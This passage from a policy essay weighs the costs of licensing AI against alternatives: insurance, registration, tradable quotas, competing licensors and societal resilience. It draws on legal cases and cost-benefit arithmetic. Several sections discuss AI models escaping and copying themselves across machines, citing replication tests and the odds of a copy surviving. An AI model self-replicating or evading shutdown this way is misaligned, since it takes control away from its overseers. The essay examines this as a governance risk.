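The scheme doesn't remove the permission-giver either. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the real authority. They suggest dividing the key among representatives of the people affected, or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent. If the keyholders ignored a vote to stop the agent and signed the licence anyway, the chips would keep running.

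## Costs to the freedom of users and developers, and less central alternatives

Even if the keyholders were honest and nobody ever captured them, people would still lose some freedom by having to ask permission, and most of those who asked would have done no harm anyway.

### Waiting and being refused

Approval delays hurt most where people work by trial and error. A graduate student who spends two days testing each variant of a model can test about 180 a year. If she had to wait three days for approval before each one, she could test only 73. Permission for a whole class of work would give her back most of that time, if someone had already thought to include her kind of work.

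A refusal loses all the benefit the request would have brought, and even honest officials have a reason to refuse too often. An official who approves a system that causes a disaster will be publicly blamed, but nobody will know if she refuses one that would have found a new cancer drug. Economists have made this complaint about drug regulators for decades.

Applicants may not know what benefits their system will bring. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, mention a bakery owner in Japan whose attempt to solve a checkout problem ended up helping cancer patients. The software learnt to recognise pastries by sight, and researchers later adapted it to recognise cancer cells. If the owner had needed to apply for permission, the only benefit they could have listed was shorter queues.

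In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of what a central planner needs to know can't reach the planner in time to be useful, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know about a particular place and moment. The argument is strong for the benefits of AI systems but weaker for their risks. A baker knows what a shorter queue is worth to her, but she can't tell whether the model she runs could break into a server. An office that tests many models and collects reports from everywhere should know more about that than any user. This suggests that a central body should estimate the danger and leave users to judge the value, which some of the alternatives to permission try to do.

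### Small firms and outside researchers

Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, an American group that campaigns for fewer restrictions on technology, describe a start-up that can't release its software until it clears a vague approval process. They also warn that states are considering licences that could make it illegal for universities and independent researchers to train advanced models without approval, though they don't name the states. Colorado offers some evidence that even much lighter duties can be a burden. Its 2024 AI law required no licence but worried the governor who signed it, and the state has since replaced it with a narrower law, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

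Safety researchers could lose more than most, because they have to do dangerous things to study them. Palisade's replication tests would have needed permission under almost any rule about copying. Its longest chain crossed four countries, so with a separate authority in each it would have needed four approvals, and a single refusal would have broken the chain. A central authority would be easier for the applicant in this case. A standing approval for replication research on prepared machines would also help, if it were open to researchers whom the AI companies dislike.

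### Watching private computers

A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home can ignore a permission rule unless someone can see what her computer is doing. Checking her files against a list of forbidden ones wouldn't catch her, because fine-tuning changes the model file's digital fingerprint. The authority would need software that inspected what every capable computer was running.

Apple announced a milder form of monitoring in 2021, in which iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them. Security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. Monitoring for AI would also make mistakes. If it covered 100 million home computers and wrongly accused one in 10,000 each year, 10,000 innocent households would have to explain themselves. And anyone who broke into the monitoring system,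 including an escaped model, might gain access to all 100 million machines.

Supporters mostly don't ask for controls on ordinary users. Aguirre's licences would affect only a handful of large companies. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family who need special approval for a home server, and they say California's SB 1047 moved in this direction. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train, and it would have required safety plans rather than approval. A good home graphics card does about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so it would take about 32,000 years to reach the computing threshold.

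Barkley and Chinault accept that the bill was aimed at the largest developers, but worry about the precedent. Their worry is reasonable, because if regulators halved the threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms, then after about 15 years a single card could reach it by running for a year. As cards improve, this would happen sooner.

### Open-weight models

A rule that required permission for every copy would end open-weight models, since every download is a copy. That would be a loss, because a hospital can run such a model without sending patient records to another company, and a researcher can study its internals. Another benefit is that nobody can switch the model off from outside, though this also worries supporters of permission. Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to disable two models for all their users, but Anthropic could not have disabled copies already on people's own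 machines.

The practical question is therefore who may publish weights, and on what conditions. One approval could cover every later download, making it the broadest possible class permission. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) want frontier models released only when the government can assure the public that they are aligned and safe. This would probably block every frontier release at present, because researchers largely don't understand how the models work inside, as Mark and Scher point out.

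A looser standard would count only marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with older models and a search engine. This is fairer to developers, but small increases in risk can add up, as they can under a waiting period. Ten releases that each add 10% to the risk multiply it by 2.6, so regulators would need to measure each release against a fixed baseline.

A national rule on publishing model weights also leaves foreign models available. Qwen, the model that copied itself through four countries, is Chinese. An American ban would have deprived Americans of their own companies' open-weight models without removing Qwen. The decision to publish matters most for the first open-weight model that can do something new and dangerous, and its developer may work in a country without such a rule.

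### Code as speech

American developers also have a First Amendment objection. Courts are very suspicious of any rule that makes people get approval before they speak, so if publishing code is speech, a permission requirement for AI might be unlawful.

In *Bernstein* (1999), the first of the main cases, a federal appeals court held that encryption source code, the version of a program that people can read, was expressive. The court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger* (2000), another court extended free-speech protection to source code in general. In *Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that programmers communicate through code, but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did.

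The newest decision gives code less protection. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for 3D-printing guns, Krause (2026) held for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Whoever claims protection has to show how people use the code to communicate. The publisher of the gun files lost because it hadn't explained this in its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling leaves an opening for technology companies that can show their code is expressive.

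Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket lists no decision yet (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

Mark and Scher think that courts will probably protect the algorithms used to train models, because engineers write and discuss them, but not the weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and weights instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only computers read, and say that the *Bernstein* court refused to protect it. But Krause points out that the court expressed "no opinion" on object code, and the *Corley* court treated object code and source code alike. This makes Mark and Scher's conclusion about weights less secure. Under Krause's test, copying weights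 to a server to run them seems purely functional, while publishing them for other researchers to study might not be.

In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) focuses on what models produce. He argues that people have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. If he is right, limiting copies might burden speech even if model weights aren't speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press, so a limit on all heavy computing would probably be safer in court than one that applied only to language models.

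Even if the First Amendment does apply, Mark and Scher think an approval regime can survive as an "administrative prior restraint", the category that covers permits for parades and film screenings. It would need four safeguards:

1. clear standards for approval and refusal
2. prompt decisions
3. access to a court
4. a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

These are good rules for a permission-giver anyway. The June order against Anthropic, which gave no reason, would have had trouble with the first.

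Judges would examine the regime more or less strictly depending on what it tests. A test of whether a model copies itself out of a sandbox concerns conduct, so the government might need to show only that the rule substantially serves an important interest. A test of whether the model will explain how to make a biological weapon concerns content, so the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. But the biological danger may be easier to prove. Mark and Scher cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. They expect judges to see the similarity between that case and one about biological weapons, but think loss of control may be too abstract for some courts. A rule about copying would therefore probably face an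 easier legal standard, but the government would have more speculative evidence to support it.

Mark and Scher see slow procedure as the largest obstacle to approval rules. No existing agency has the necessary authority, and courts now want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance. A significant rule then normally goes through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. This can take 240 days, not counting drafting, and a company that builds a new model every 30 days could finish eight in that time. Congress can exempt the agency from most of these steps, but without public comment the bakers and graduate students would lose a chance to explain how the rule would burden them.

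### The right to compute

Some states have tried to protect computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets the government restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act counts a permit requirement as a restriction, so a Montana agency that wanted to require permission to copy a model would have to show that its purpose was of the highest order and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. The act's examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances from data centres. They don't mention escaped AI systems, but the list isn't exhaustive.

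The act doesn't prevent a national permission regime, because it binds only the state and its local governments and doesn't affect federal law. Its safety requirement is modest. A company that lets AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, must write a risk management policy, but only after deploying the system. Although an earlier title of the bill mentioned shutdown capabilities, the final text doesn't require them.

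Other states have been slower. ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, has a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, with much the same wording as Montana's law. An Ohio bill would stop state and local bodies from using permit requirements to restrict lawful computing, according to the legislature's analysis. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that New Hampshire's bill went to further study and did not become law. Idaho's failed in committee. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* argues that such laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as large companies are racing to build data centres.

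### When the benefit exceeds the risk

Behind the legal tests is a simple piece of arithmetic. An act is worth allowing if

benefit > probability of disaster × loss.

An act with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss should bring a benefit of more than $100,000. At that level of risk, training a model for a bank would pass, but fine-tuning one on old recipes wouldn't. The table shows how the required benefit changes when the probability is 100 times lower or higher, and when the loss is $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year.

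| Probability of disaster | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $1 trillion |

The lowest bar, which lets almost everything through, and the highest, which stops almost everything, differ by a factor of a billion. Two reasonable people might disagree by a factor of ten or 100 about what a new model is worth to a hospital, but probably not by a factor of a billion. Supporters and critics of permission can therefore agree about the benefits of AI and still reach opposite conclusions.

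Uncertainty about the probability also raises the bar. Suppose the three probabilities in the table are equally likely to be right. Their average is about one in 300, so with a loss of $1 billion the bar is $3.4 million, 34 times higher than under the middle estimate. Nearly all of that average comes from the high estimate. Critics can fairly reply that benefits are uncertain too, and that the occasional bakery whose work turns out to be useful in medicine raises the average benefit in the same way.

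If 10,000 companies each take an independent one in 10,000 risk of disaster, there is a 63% chance of at least one. If each disaster costs $1 billion and each risky act earns more than $100,000, society still comes out ahead on average. This reasoning fails if the first disaster is irreversible and ends all further activity, because no later gains could offset it.

Waiting is also more valuable when an act can't be undone. Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring a benefit of $5 million, with the same three possible probabilities and a loss of $1 billion. Releasing it now is worth $1.6 million on average, so the simple rule allows it. But suppose a year of tests would reveal the true probability and the delay would reduce the benefit to $4 million. Waiting would then be worth $2.6 million on average, because the developer could release the model in the two safer cases and keep it private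 in the third. An operator who can stop an act at any time has much less reason to wait, because she can start now and stop if the tests go badly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of calculation for the largest risks. They argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to notice and correct mistakes. But even without naming a probability, anyone who allows an act worth $100,000 that might cost $100 trillion is behaving as though the probability of that loss were below one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that, by this reasoning, anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can forbid anything. Both points seem right. The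 rule is useful when there is evidence from which to estimate the probability, and there is very little for an escape that ends in global disaster.

A body that grants permission also makes mistakes. Suppose it receives 100,000 applications, of which 100 are dangerous, and each dangerous one has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $1 billion. If it judges 95% of each kind correctly, it prevents an expected loss of $950 million and refuses 4,995 harmless applications. Even before counting losses from delay, the requirement is worthwhile only if the refused harmless acts would have been worth less than about $190,000 each on average. Large training runs are few and easier to examine individually. For small acts such as home fine-tuning, the same error rate would do far more harm than good unless the danger were much greater.

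### Liability with compulsory insurance

Montana's test is whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. The hardest case for every alternative is an escaped copy that nobody owns, such as an open-weight model still running on strangers' machines after the person who started it has disappeared.

Compulsory insurance applies the benefit rule without needing an official to decide. An insurer that sees one chance in 10,000 of a $1 billion claim will charge a little over $100,000, and the developer will go ahead only if the act is worth more than that. Because the insurer judges the risk and the developer judges the benefit, this answers Hayek's objection quite well. It also helps if the courts can hold somebody liable. National Law Review reports that since January, developers and users in California have been unable to defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

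Insurance works badly for the largest losses. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so it has no reason to charge for the rest of a $100 trillion disaster, and its premium would be 10,000 times too low. An insurer that refused to cover an act would in effect be denying permission for it, though the developer could try another insurer.

An ownerless copy has no insurance policy, and its victims have nobody to sue. Britain makes motor insurers pay into a common fund for victims of hit-and-run drivers. AI insurers could pay into a similar fund, which could also hire people to track down escaped copies. The fund would compensate some victims, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to access the machines where a copy is running.

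### Registration without approval

Requiring users to register burdens them much less than requiring them to ask permission, because nobody has to wait for approval. It also lets the authority learn what people are doing before it decides whether to restrict it. Even a registration requirement may face a legal challenge in the United States, because it forces companies to disclose information. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a court found California's law on disclosing training data probably constitutional. The case is now on appeal, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for SpaceXAI, the company that sued, could endanger other AI disclosure laws.

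A register wouldn't stop an escaped copy of an AI system or show where it was. But if investigators obtained the copy's files, a lineage record might show which model it came from and whose security failed, and that developer could explain how the model usually behaves.

### Tradable quotas

An authority could instead cap the number of running instances, at ten million for example, and let people buy and sell permits to run them. If a hospital will pay $500 a month for an instance and an advertiser only $50, the hospital gets the permit and no official has to compare medicine with advertising. The United States has used this method since 1995 to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, at a lower cost than most people expected.

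A cap on the total number of instances controls crowding and wages much better than it controls escape. A tonne of sulphur dioxide does similar damage whichever power station in a region emits it, but an instance of a model that can break into servers is far more dangerous than an instance of a weak model. The authority could require more permits for more dangerous models, but then it would again have to judge how dangerous each model is.

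An escaped copy runs without a permit. If it multiplied, the authority could withdraw permits to keep the total number of running copies constant, but that would shut down hospitals' copies to make room for the escaped ones.

### Competing licensors

Private licensors could compete to approve AI systems under government supervision. Competition would give them a reason to answer quickly and to learn about unusual uses, but also a reason to say yes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

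Competing licensors can be too lax as a group even if each one is honest. Suppose each of ten licensors wrongly approves 5% of dangerous systems, independently of the others. A developer who can apply to all ten has about a 40% chance of getting a dangerous system approved. Making one licensor's refusal binding on the rest would fix this, but it would remove much of the protection against a single unreasonable licensor.

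If the escaped copy came from a licensed model, the licensor could be required to pay for part of the search, which would make it more careful next time. But licensors have no connection with a copy of an unlicensed model.

### Stronger defences in society

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience. They argue that restricting access to AI concentrates it and creates single points of failure, and that defences often work better further from the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check who sent it and where the links go. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software, better vaccines and cleaner indoor air.

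These defences are the only alternative here that acts on the ownerless copy directly, because a well-protected server keeps it out whoever started it. At the success rates in Palisade's tests, a copy needed between about three and 17 tries to produce another. If each try carries a 10% chance that defenders notice and remove the copy, it has a 73% chance of surviving three tries but only a 17% chance of surviving 17. Better security therefore makes each try less likely to work and gives defenders more chances to catch the copy before it produces another.

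Resilience depends on other people, who may not do the work. The owner of a $55 television box suffers little when it runs somebody else's software, and may never install an update. A model could also learn new methods of attack faster than companies repair old systems. Resilience doesn't require users to get permission, but it costs money every year, even when there are no attacks.

In 2025 Buterin wrote that if liability proved insufficient, he would favour a stronger measure: a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, and the signatures would work for every chip or for none. The bodies therefore couldn't favour one company or punish another, and they wouldn't review applications. But an accidental shutdown would be expensive, and if each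 body failed to sign in one week out of 1,000, there would be one about every six years. A shutdown would also stop only the escaped copies running in data centres, not those on television boxes.
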